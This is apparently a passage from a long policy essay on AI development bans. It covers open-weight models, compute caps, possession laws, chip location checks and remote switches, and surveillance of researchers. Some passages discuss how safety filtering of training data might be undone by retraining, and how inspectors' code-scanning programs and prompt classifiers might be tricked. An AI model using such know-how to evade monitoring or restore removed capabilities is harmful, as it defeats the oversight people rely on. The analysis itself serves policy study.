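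A publication ban would also affect people who only read the restricted papers. During the First World War, scientists on each side lost access to the other side's journals, and an Allied boycott of German and Austrian scientists prolonged the split into the 1920s. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, found that the share of citations going to the other side's recent research fell by about 85%. Citations to its pre-war research fell much less, so scientists were probably unaware of the new work and not just refusing to cite it.

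American biochemists had relied heavily on the best research from the other side in the war, while American biologists had relied more on research from home. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30% compared with the biologists'. Output fell most among the most productive scientists. The war could have harmed the two groups differently for other reasons, but the general result held when Iaria and colleagues accounted for war deaths and excluded chemists, who did much of the weapons work.

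### Movement abroad

American stem-cell research recovered partly because scientists found ways around the funding limits. Papers by purely American teams fell sharply, but papers written with foreign colleagues fell only in 2001. The average drop was 33% at the leading 25 universities and 46% at other American institutions. Harvard had raised about $50 million from donors for its stem-cell institute by 2006 and kept the restricted work physically separate from federally funded projects.

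The 2024 version of the study by Flynn and colleagues found that ethnically Chinese students became 16% less likely to start a doctorate in the United States between 2016 and 2019, and more likely to choose another English-speaking country. Established Chinese scientists also worked less with Americans. The American share of their international collaborations fell by 15.4 percentage points between 2015 and 2022, while the share involving other Western countries rose by 10.2 points, according to figures that Ganguli and MacGarvie cite. The world therefore lost less than the United States did, although researchers who change direction tend to produce less influential work for a time.

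### What carries over to machine learning

If both the United States and China enforced a ban, researchers would lose most of these ways to continue restricted work. Bush's policy withdrew one source of money, whereas MIRI's draft would forbid anyone to fund banned work and would stop researchers from continuing it in another member country. Restricted research would probably fall further than stem cell research did and would not recover after three years. Some displaced researchers would move into permitted subjects such as drug discovery, which could offset part of the collateral loss there.

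Uncertainty about the rules would probably do more harm in machine learning than in microbiology. A microbiologist can check whether a pathogen is on the government's list, while someone with a more efficient training method would have to guess how officials would classify it. But a precise list leaves gaps. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (2026) criticises the American pathogen rules for covering only whole genomes.

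Embryonic stem-cell research was also tiny by comparison. It received about $24 million in federal funding in 2005, and only a handful of laboratories had the necessary skills before 2001. The field was small enough that officials could discuss unclear cases with researchers, as in cryptography around 1980.

Machine learning also moves faster. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a paper held back for two and a half years would describe a method about 16 times less efficient than the newest ones. That was the typical extra delay for secret patents from the early 1940s. A biologist cut off from new AI papers might therefore fall behind more quickly than the biochemists did after 1914, though she would miss fewer advances if the ban slowed AI research as intended.

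The biochemists lost access to a literature that had been open. Leading AI companies already keep many of their best methods secret, so outsiders would lose less from a publication ban than the biochemists did from the war. The ban would also be harder to study, because counting papers wouldn't show whether a company had stopped its research or only stopped publishing it.

Scientists whose own work stays lawful, but who depend on restricted research or fear investigation, are estimated to lose between 2% of their output (the bottom of the earlier China Initiative range) and about 30% (the figure for the biochemists). A cautious guess for an AI ban would span that whole range. If a fifth of the researchers in a neighbouring field were affected in these ways, the field would lose between 0.4% and 6% of its output.

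A comparable range can't be estimated for science as a whole because nobody knows how many researchers would be exposed. The effect could also exceed the upper figure, because none of these studies covers a ban on an entire line of research that is backed by prison sentences and that researchers can't escape by moving to another country.

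## Open-source software and models already released

Restrictions on new research would not remove what developers have already put online, including general tools for building neural networks, code and instructions for training particular models, and trained weights. Much of this material is free, and people use it for many things besides frontier AI.

Ball's draft statute distinguishes an open-weights release, which makes a model's parameters available for download, from an open-source release, which adds the code and training data under a recognised open-source licence. Most well-known open models are only open-weight.

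### Tools, recipes and weights

PyTorch is the most popular library for building neural networks. It calculates how much each weight contributed to a model's error and divides the arithmetic among chips. A program that counts cells in microscope images uses the same PyTorch functions as a chatbot, so banning PyTorch would disrupt much of science.

MIRI's draft would not ban existing open-source AI software, but it could affect future versions. Its definition of "methods used to create frontier models" includes optimisers, which calculate how far to adjust each weight, and ways of splitting training between chips. PyTorch's developers regularly improve both. Article VIII would restrict an improvement only if the gain was large, but volunteers would have to judge the size of the gain before accepting each other's code. Hivemind, a library for training models over the internet on many people's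 computers, would be more likely to be restricted, because the draft also covers ways to train models outside monitored facilities.

Software that only runs finished models should be at less risk of restriction, since the definition excludes methods that don't change a model's parameters. The distinction is less clear in practice, because some of this software also speeds up training. Reinforcement learning requires a model to produce huge numbers of answers, and programs such as vLLM make models answer faster.

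Some developers, including the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, publish everything needed to repeat their training runs. The institute does this for its OLMo models. Its 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model was trained on about 6 trillion tokens, which took 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual formula. Under MIRI's draft, anyone could presumably still read the recipe, but following it in full would be illegal without an exemption. The institute also couldn't publish a much more efficient recipe if officials had banned the method.

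The US bill bans systems, not tools or instructions, so PyTorch's volunteers seem safe from prosecution. Someone who published instructions for building a model with a forbidden trait would be at greater risk, because prosecutors might argue that they had helped develop it. The two proposals differ most on trained weights. MIRI's draft lets people keep the models they have, while the US bill would ban possession of some of them.

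### Why nobody can recall released weights

A model's weights are an ordinary computer file. Someone who has downloaded them can run the model without an internet connection or the developer's permission. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits shrinks the file to 35 gigabytes and slightly reduces accuracy. The smaller version fits on a memory stick and can run on two RTX 5090 graphics cards.

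A developer can do little to withdraw a model once copies spread, as Meta found in 2023. It offered the weights of its first LLaMA models only to approved researchers, but within about a week somebody had posted them on a file-sharing network, where each person who downloads a file also passes pieces of it on to others. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies stayed available. Websites can block a known file by its digital fingerprint, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so this method misses the copies that people constantly make by rounding, merging and retraining models.

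According to its summary, the US bill by Sanders and Casar would have a new department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Officials could watch a company delete a model from its own servers, but they would have no complete list of the people who had downloaded an openly released model.

Hosted models are much easier to withdraw because customers never receive the weights. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department issued the export order that Noble and McSherry criticise, and Anthropic withdrew Mythos 5 and Fable 5 until 1 July. Ted Lieu, a California congressman, said in his office's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill* that the department acted because of the models' hacking abilities. Customers who had done nothing wrong lost both models for 19 days. If Anthropic had published the weights, the same order could have stopped it from supplying new copies,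 but people who already had a copy could have kept using it.

### What a limit on further training would stop

Scher and colleagues would cap further training at 10²³ FLOP for every model that existed before the agreement, whatever its size. They chose this cap because governments can't stop people from using released weights. Ordinary adaptation uses far less compute than that.

Suppose a law firm wants an open model with 70 billion parameters to learn its style of contract from 100 million tokens of old documents, about as much text as 800 novels. The training takes

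6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸ = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

This is less than 1/200 of the draft's threshold for requiring approval. A single H100 at full rated speed could do the arithmetic in 12 hours.

Memory is a bigger obstacle for the firm than the law would be. Adjusting every weight in the standard way takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1.1 terabytes, the capacity of 14 H100s. Most people instead leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra ones. In 2023, researchers at the University of Washington used this approach to adapt a model with 65 billion parameters on one chip with 48 gigabytes of memory.

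The table shows how much more text the firm could use before it reached the limits.

| Training text | Compute (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s at full speed | Rule in MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 44 minutes | None |
| 10 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 3 days | None |
| 100 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10²² | 1 month | Approval and monitoring |
| 1 trillion tokens | 4.2 × 10²³ | 10 months | Prohibited without a carve-out |

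The cap would stop some important improvements, though. By the figures in MIRI's draft, DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its V3 model and 4 × 10²⁴ for R1, which it made by training V3 further to reason. The figures are rounded, but the extra training probably used several times the compute the cap allows.

It would be much harder to stop R1's abilities from spreading to smaller models. DeepSeek trained several open models on 800,000 examples, mostly written by its own models. One of them, a version of Meta's Llama with 70 billion parameters, solved 70% of the problems in an American mathematics competition, compared with 80% for R1. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the model was trained on each one twice, the training took about 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, a third of the approval threshold. A ban that began after R1's release might therefore prevent a better version of R1, but people could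 lawfully keep making smaller models that were nearly as good as R1.

The draft's definition of a training run also seems to leave open whether officials would add together several runs on the same model. If they didn't, a developer could stay under the cap by stopping and starting again.

### The best open model in late 2026

The strongest open-weight models are now Chinese. The Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. Moonshot calls it the company's most capable open-weight model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models on an index kept by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

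The best open models are some months behind the best closed ones, though the gap varies by task. Moonshot says its model rivals the leading American models at coding, but in the TheoPhysEval physics test described earlier, the better open-weight model solved little more than half as many problems as GPT-6 Astra.

K3.1 Pro is the kind of upgrade that MIRI's cap is meant to prevent. It has the same base as the earlier 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot used substantially more compute for reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task. If this training took more than 10²³ FLOP, which seems likely for a model of this size, the draft would have prohibited it.

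Moonshot also tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous before releasing it by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The model it replaced, Kimi K3, had scored only 33%, so the released model is still far better at hacking.

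Other people may be able to restore what Moonshot removed. In 2025 researchers at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute filtered text related to biological weapons out of a small model's training data from the start. The model resisted attempts to teach it the subject with up to 300 million tokens of such text, much more than earlier safeguards had withstood. But the model had only 6.9 billion parameters, so even the longest attempts took only about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A determined person could use hundreds of times as much computation without needing approval under MIRI's draft. K3.1 Pro may be easier to retrain, because it probably retains anything its base model had learned about hacking.

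A large model's size gives governments some control over its use. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes up 1.4 terabytes. Anyone can store that on a cheap hard drive, but holding it all in fast memory takes 18 H100s, two more than MIRI's limit for unmonitored chips. People could stay under the limit by using chips with more memory or by running the model very slowly. Most will rent access from a hosting company, which a government can order to stop offering the model.

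### Whether owning a model could become a crime

The US bill's ban on possession covers systems that can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers. A university that kept a copy of K3.1 Pro would have trouble arguing that a model that scored 81% on a hacking test lacked this ability. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the penalties extend to recklessness, so a university that knew about the score and kept the file anyway might be liable even if it had no intention of hacking anyone.

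A defence lawyer could argue that a file of model weights is not a system and displays no traits until somebody runs it. If a court accepted this, the law would cover people who used the model but not those who only stored it. Congress could close the gap by adding weights to the definition.

Someone who downloaded a model legally might still be punished for keeping it after a ban. The US Constitution forbids punishing people for what they did before a law existed, but keeping something afterwards is a new act. In *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925), the Supreme Court upheld a Georgia law against possessing alcohol, even for a man who had lawfully bought his before the state passed it. Federal Prohibition, however, let people keep alcohol they had already bought and drink it at home.

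The First Amendment might protect some private owners of model weights. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not punish a man for having obscene films in his own home. But films communicate something to viewers, and Mark and Scher expect courts to treat weights as instructions to a machine. The Court has also accepted possession bans in other cases where the harm to third parties was serious.

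The treaty that Miotti co-wrote would ban possession too, for every model above 10²⁴ FLOP. A possession ban can reduce open use without any prosecutions, because universities, companies and model-hosting websites would mostly delete their copies. For the same reason, it would harm lawful users much more than MIRI's approach would. A hobbyist could delete a file in seconds, but a company might have to rebuild a product around another model. Exempting models released before the law would avoid most of this harm, but it would also let people keep models with the hacking abilities that worry the sponsors.

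### Two earlier bills

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has introduced two bills that would have applied to open models without banning superintelligence. Congress has passed neither. The first, introduced in January 2025, would have prohibited importing AI technology from China, exporting it to China, and conducting joint AI research. *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* (Gupta and Reddie, 2025) shows how such a law can cover ordinary software.

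PyTorch, vLLM and NumPy, a library for numerical calculation, all contain code by people at Chinese companies and universities. An American company that used them could be importing Chinese AI technology. To comply, it would have to trace the origin of each part. The US government has required lists of software components since 2021, but agencies and companies still struggle to trace the components.

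The export ban would have had a similar effect on publishing. Gupta and Reddie argue that a student in California who posted AI code online would have made an illegal export if a Chinese university downloaded it. Large companies could afford to check who downloads their code, but students and start-ups mostly couldn't. The bill also defined AI so broadly that it covered practically all software. Under the same wording, an American who downloaded K3.1 Pro would be importing Chinese AI, so the law would cut Americans off from the best open models.

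Gupta and Reddie also think that separation wastes effort. China has built MindSpore, its own alternative to PyTorch, and tuned it for Huawei's chips. They argue that the same engineering work could have improved PyTorch on every type of chip. Less effort would be wasted under an agreement that China had joined, since neither country would need to keep out the other's lawful software.

Hawley's second bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025; S. 2938), was narrower. It would require developers of advanced systems to take part in a federal testing programme and, on request, to give the energy secretary their code, training data and weights. Nobody could deploy an advanced system without complying, and the bill counts an open-source release as deployment. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

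According to Congress Docket, the bill covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, although the energy secretary could propose another definition for Congress to approve. The 10²⁶ threshold would have excluded the open models of the time. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, one of the largest of them, with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

If open models passed the threshold, the bill could cover small companies that use them, because its definition of a developer includes anyone who owns or substantially modifies an advanced system for commercial use. A company of five people that retrained a downloaded model might have to join the testing programme, and officials could ask it for training data it had never seen. If it failed to comply for a month, it would owe at least $30 million. Congress could fix this by making only the original developer responsible, but then nobody would test the modified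 version.

### What people would lose without new releases

Open models already account for a substantial share of AI use. Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue studied OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, and found in 2025 that open models handled about 20% of the tokens. Closed models cost about six times as much on average. OpenRouter's customers are mostly programmers who choose their own models, so the share among the general public could well be lower. The figure also excludes people who run models on their own computers.

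At that difference in price, a small firm that spends $1,000 a month on open models would pay about $6,000 for the same use of closed models. It wouldn't face this increase at once under MIRI's draft, because existing open models would remain. But if no new open competitor could appear, companies with closed models would have less reason to cut their prices. Firms that handle medical or legal records also value open models because the records can stay on their own computers.

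Researchers need a model's weights to study its internal calculations, and a fixed copy lets another laboratory repeat an experiment years later. A study of Fable 5 would have stopped when Anthropic withdrew the model on 12 June, but no company or government could have interrupted a study of a downloaded model. Anthropic's policy on competitors also allowed it to secretly worsen its own models, which a company can't do to a model running on somebody else's computer.

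A ban on large training runs would also deny stronger systems to customers of closed models, so the loss of stronger open models is in large part intended. MIRI's training limits would still let people build and release small open models, and medium-sized ones with permission.

Open developers could lose more under the US bill. Roll Call reports that, after the pause, developers would have to submit plans before starting work on an advanced system and get final approval before deploying it publicly. Officials could approve a trial of a hosted model and withdraw permission later, but they would have to decide once on an open model, considering everything that other people might turn it into. They would probably refuse open models more often, and a volunteer project might never get as far as applying.

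### Whether open release would make a ban unenforceable

Supporters of a ban have good reason to worry about open releases before any ban begins. MIRI's draft focuses on what people may build, on the assumption that the models they already have are safe enough to run without supervision. A single catastrophically dangerous model would undermine this approach, as Barnett argues, because governments would then have to control its use as well. Officials could have that model switched off, as they did in June, if it ran only on the developer's servers, but if the weights were public they would have to look for copies on private computers.

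Yudkowsky and colleagues think an Anthropic model had reached the hacking ability of a nation state by March 2026. If open models are less than a year behind, people should be able to download one with that ability by the spring of 2027, unless its developers hold it back. A ban would start from whatever open models already existed, and each stronger release would increase the danger from the unmonitored computers that MIRI wants to leave alone.

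Stopping open releases wouldn't solve the whole problem, because thieves could steal the weights of a closed model and a hostile government could train its own. The open models already released haven't made a ban pointless. When MIRI wrote its draft, dozens of models already exceeded the draft's limit, and MIRI judged that stopping later ones would still be worthwhile. Even a very good hacking model isn't a superintelligence, and people can use it to find and fix security flaws as well as to attack.

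A government could also delay open releases instead of forbidding them. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own service for about 11 days before it published the weights. A law could extend that period to several months for the most capable models, giving outside testers time to look for dangers while the developer could still withdraw the model. Researchers and small firms would get the same models later, and would lose much less than under a ban. The delay would have to apply in China, where developers make the best open models. Officials would also still need the power to refuse a release if testers found a model too dangerous to publish.

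## Surveillance and civil liberties under a ban

Governments can't enforce limits on training, research or open models unless they can find out who is breaking them. Most AI chips are in data centres, so inspectors can check on them without learning much about anybody's private life. Checking on research is more intrusive because it means monitoring people's conversations, notebooks and laptops.

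### Inspectors, cameras and remote switches

Scher and colleagues would put every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents under continuous monitoring. Inspectors could work on site, install tamper-proof cameras and measure electricity use, heat and network traffic. The monitoring could also include devices that let the United States and China switch chips off remotely if nobody could verify what the chips were doing.

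Finding hidden clusters would take ordinary detective work. Governments could go through sales and financial records, interview technicians who build data centres and send police after suspected smugglers. They would also try to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. Three RTX 5090 gaming cards exceed that limit, so a shop might have to report a customer who bought three. Scher and colleagues do not propose registering every chip, because they expect few loose chips to remain once officials have catalogued the clusters.

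A government that suspected a secret site could ask for a challenge inspection. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours, and in the meantime foreign officials could search people and vehicles leaving it. The United States and China would both have to approve each inspection, so either could block one on its own territory.

Much of this resembles nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) collects data from more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors around the world. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Neither arrangement requires officials to know much about people who don't work at the plants.

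Unlike reactors, data centres process people's words, so inspecting them can intrude on privacy. Inspectors can check fairly easily that nobody is training a large new model, but to check that nobody is using an existing model for forbidden research, they need to know what users ask it. Scher suggests running automatic classifiers on every prompt and answer. Many AI companies already do this to catch prohibited uses, but under a ban they would have to prove to outside inspectors that the classifiers covered practically everything. The classifiers would process a patient's questions about her illness as well as a researcher's code. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought models weren't yet good enough at AI research for their use in it to matter much, but that position is harder to maintain now.

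### Chip tracking in the US Congress

Congress may soon require some tracking of AI chips even without a ban. Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China. On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott agreed to attach it and two other export bills to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). No other lawmaker had to approve the plan, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. A day later, leaders had not released the final text.

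The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips shipped abroad. It lists on-site audits, certificates from American companies that control the chips, and "ping-based" checks as possible methods.

A ping check relies on timing. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip sends back a reply that only it could have produced. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after *t* milliseconds, the signal has gone there and back, so

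distance from the server ≤ 100 × *t* kilometres

A chip that replies to a signal within 2 milliseconds is no more than 200 kilometres from the sender. The owner can make the chip look more distant by delaying the reply, but can't make the signal travel faster. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen, but the method doesn't show what the chip is computing.

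NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* opposes built-in controls that could disable a chip without its owner's consent, and points out that hospitals use its GPUs in MRI machines and airports use them to track aircraft. PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025) reports the company's further arguments that owners can turn off a software feature such as a phone finder, and that engineers can patch a flaw in software but not one built into hardware. Nvidia cites the Clipper Chip as an example, a 1993 device that encrypted telephone calls but gave the US government a way to decrypt them. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found that users could block the government's access while keeping the encryption.

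These are good objections to a remote off switch but weak ones to a location check. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that a location check needs no such switch, and attributes Nvidia's resistance largely to a fear of losing foreign customers' trust. Fortune (2025) reported that Chinese regulators had summoned the company in the summer of 2025 over claims that it could track and disable its chips.

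The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* overstates its case when it replies that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The sentence it quotes only rules out reading the Act as requiring them. Reuters reported that Foster had earlier planned to go further and stop unlicensed chips from starting up. MIRI's draft does provide for remote deactivation, so Nvidia's objections apply to it in full.

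The industry's claim that tracking might not work is now weaker. In March 2026 its trade association called the Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Foster says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could meet them (Newsroom America, 2026, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*). On 30 November Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must use its tracking software, which already covers more than 100,000 GPUs (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). A government could later use the same software to enforce a compute cap, which supporters of a ban would find convenient and opponents would call an example of how surveillance spreads.

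### How many researchers governments would watch

The number of people under surveillance depends on whom officials consider capable of advancing AI. Scher and colleagues give these estimates:

| Group | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at the top AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend the leading AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
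| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Several million to tens of millions |

The second figure is a rough estimate. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors named in reports on six models, got 2,708, and allowed for companies that publish no such lists.

Article IX of the draft would have each country set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers whose work is close to restricted research. American and Chinese officials could interview these researchers and anyone who used to do restricted research. Governments could also monitor where both groups worked. The United States and China could place auditors inside organisations they considered risky, including former AI laboratories.

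Under a ban, an engineer could face interviews for years because of a job that was legal when she held it, even if nobody suspected her of a crime. Her own government could send an observer to monitor the interviewers' conduct. That might reassure an American facing Chinese officials, but a Chinese engineer might fear the observer more than the interviewers.

Informants would help governments find secret projects without watching everyone. Article X would cancel confidentiality agreements that stop people from reporting violations, forbid retaliation against informants and their families, and offer them asylum. Scher and colleagues also consider paying informants, but warn that this may look like paying citizens to betray their countries. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion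 since 2010.

Keeping informants anonymous is hard because an employer can see who talks to the inspectors. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues suggest having every employee meet the inspectors for the same length of time. They admit this is impractical at a company such as TSMC, which has about 100,000 staff.

### Twenty-eight ways to check on research

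Scher's June 2026 paper on verification lists 28 mechanisms for checking that nobody is doing forbidden research, arranged by target and by a rough judgement of their benefits and drawbacks. The table sorts them by how much they intrude on individuals.

| What officials would examine | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Little or nothing about individuals (8) | Protected channels for informants; public statements by leaders; education for researchers; tests of finished models for unexplained gains; checks at chip factories; preventing the development of AI that can do AI research; preventing its spread; keeping existing methods and data secure |
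| Organisations' records and machines (10) | Signed statements of compliance; record-keeping; advance registration of research plans; review before publication; automated code review; checks on chip-design software; review of training methods; review of training data; classification of what chips are doing; limiting chips to approved models |
| Named people at work (4) | Interviews; resident auditors; monitoring software on work devices; secure workplaces without personal devices |
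| Private communications, property or loyalties (6) | Intelligence gathering on known targets; intelligence gathering to find unknown ones; search warrants; lie detectors; sting operations; reading what people ask AI systems |

A mechanism can restrict people heavily without intruding on their privacy. In prepublication review, for example, officials see only what a researcher already planned to publish, but they can stop her from publishing it.

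Scher thinks the best ways to expose secret projects would be informants, one of the mildest mechanisms, and intelligence gathering, one of the most intrusive. For organisations that declare themselves, he prefers automatic checks. A program could read a company's code and report only whether it contained a forbidden method, so inspectors would not see the rest of the code unless the program reported one. Inspectors would still have to make sure that the program ran every time and that nobody had tricked it.

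Scher concedes that some of the mechanisms "might be undesirable upon further inspection". He warns that without adequate safeguards, governments could use them for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He doesn't say which ones he would drop. Lie detectors are an obvious candidate, since scientists have not established that they work for screening. The CIA and the NSA nevertheless require all their staff to take polygraph tests. Scher thinks even an unreliable signal could be a useful reason to investigate further, but that depends on how many innocent people it would flag.

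### False alarms

As an illustration, suppose that 10 of the 70,000 people who attend AI conferences are secretly doing banned research, and that officials screen everyone with a test that is wrong about 1% of people. The test will probably catch all ten. It will also flag

0.01 × 69,990 ≈ 700 innocent people

Only one in 71 people the test flags is guilty. If officials repeat it every year for ten years, and its errors are random, it will flag about 6,700 innocent people at least once. Screening 8 million people who have basic skills would flag 80,000 innocent people each time.

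A second test with the same error rate would cut the 700 to seven, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. Somebody who fails a polygraph because she is nervous will probably fail the next one too. A different kind of check, such as whether she has access to chips, would be a better second test.

Real lie detectors are much worse than this imaginary test. In 2003 the US National Research Council calculated that if 10 of 10,000 government employees were spies, a polygraph sensitive enough to catch eight of them would also flag about 1,600 loyal staff.

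A flag can't justify searching somebody's home when 70 out of 71 flags are wrong. Screening therefore makes more sense for the 5,000 people at the top companies, where a 1% error rate would wrongly flag about 50, and when a flag leads only to a review of records the employer already keeps.

### Bostrom's case for extreme monitoring

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the best-known argument for watching everyone in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, or grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks this is partly luck. Nuclear weapons need scarce materials, but he imagines a world in which anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

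Nick Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and countries can't reliably solve global problems together. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would cause mass destruction even if they would suffer greatly for it.

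Some invented numbers show why ordinary policing would not be enough. Suppose a black ball gives a million people the means to destroy civilisation, and one of them tries each year. If the police stop 99% of attempts, the chance of disaster over a century is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

To reduce it to 1%, they would have to stop 99.99%. Bostrom imagines policing that effective as a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software flags suspicious behaviour for officers to check. He doesn't recommend building one now, and he warns that even preparing for one creates a risk of totalitarianism. But he thinks something like it might be the only protection in a vulnerable world.

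One reply is that the remedy might do harm as permanent as the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a totalitarian world government could last indefinitely, because its subjects would have no freer country to envy or escape to. He guessed that there was a 5% chance of such a government arising within a thousand years and lasting at least a thousand more. Bostrom accepts this danger, so he and Caplan differ mainly over which catastrophe is more likely.

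Others would rather strengthen defences. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued for speeding up technologies that protect people, such as vaccines and secure software. Scher and colleagues answer that some weapons, perhaps including biological ones, may remain cheap to use and extremely hard to stop. Attackers may also have an early advantage even where defences eventually prevail.

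In practice, tags on citizens do not restrain the government that reads them. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem in verifying a ban, and a state is the most likely owner of one. Bostrom's panopticon would have to be combined with strong global government to deal with that.

Bostrom's argument also supports a ban on AI more than it supports watching everyone, as long as building a superintelligence takes thousands of chips, because governments can guard the chips as they guard uranium. If a few gaming cards ever became enough, AI would be much closer to the bomb Bostrom imagines, which is made of glass and metal.

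### Whether a ban or a race concentrates more power

Critics such as Belrose fear that the powers would become permanent. The history of the Patriot Act gives this fear some support. Congress passed the act six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, and one section, which let investigators demand business records, was due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress kept renewing it, and the NSA relied on it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk until 2015. The section lapsed in March 2020, more than 14 years late. MIRI's draft provides for a review conference every three years but sets no end date.

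Scher and colleagues reply that a race is worse. If a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history, with very little public oversight. A ban would give countries time to set up institutions that could prevent this.

That danger exists only if somebody can control a superintelligence, which weakens the reply. MIRI expects that nobody could with present methods, in which case the one to ten people would die with everyone else. The reply is therefore most persuasive to people who expect alignment to succeed, and they have less reason to want a ban.

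It also compares a ban only with an unrestrained race. Amodei proposes independent evaluators inside the largest companies, who could limit the owners' power without anyone tracking academics.

Scher and colleagues add that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, including of Americans, and that it inspects nuclear facilities and restricts nuclear research. These precedents show that the measures are feasible, but they won't reassure people who object to existing surveillance. Scher and colleagues suggest control by several countries as a safeguard, but this would protect governments from one another better than it would protect citizens. Under Article X, the Coalition Technical Body would have to pass everything it learned to the United States and China unfiltered, so both could receive records of interviews with researchers in France or India.

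The reply is convincing for chip monitoring, which would give governments little power over individuals that they don't already have. It is much less convincing for the interviews and the reading of prompts, because a government that wanted to persecute scientists or dissidents would find both useful, regardless of what happened with superintelligence.

### Safeguards from arms control and search law

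Arms inspectors have long worked under limits that an AI agreement could copy. IAEA staff face criminal penalties for leaking what they learn, and a country can reject an individual inspector. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections of any site in a member country, and the country cannot refuse them, although no member has ever requested one.

When the US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, senators required the government to respect the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. If an owner refuses a challenge inspection, officials must show a judge probable cause to believe someone has broken the law. For a routine inspection of a declared site, they need only an administrative warrant, which is easier to get. Congress could attach the same condition to an AI treaty, but the judge would have to decide within the draft treaty's 24-hour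 limit. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches.

American courts would probably treat data centres and researchers differently. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed warrantless inspections of closely regulated businesses, in that case a vehicle scrapyard, if the law set clear limits. A licensed data centre might well qualify, but a professor's home would not. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down a rule that made hotels show police their guest registers on demand, because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. Sellers of graphics cards could seek the same protection for their customer lists.

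*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) requires police to get a warrant before they obtain a week of somebody's location records from a phone company. Months of chatbot prompts can reveal more than those records. Courts could extend the warrant rule to prompts, or Congress could write it into the law, allow automatic screening only for forbidden research, and forbid officials to use the results for anything else, such as tax or immigration cases.

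Chinese researchers would have no comparable protection, because China's courts answer to the Communist Party. The agreement would have to provide that protection, for example by letting interviewees choose a third country for the interview and bring their families.

### How small a dangerous project can become

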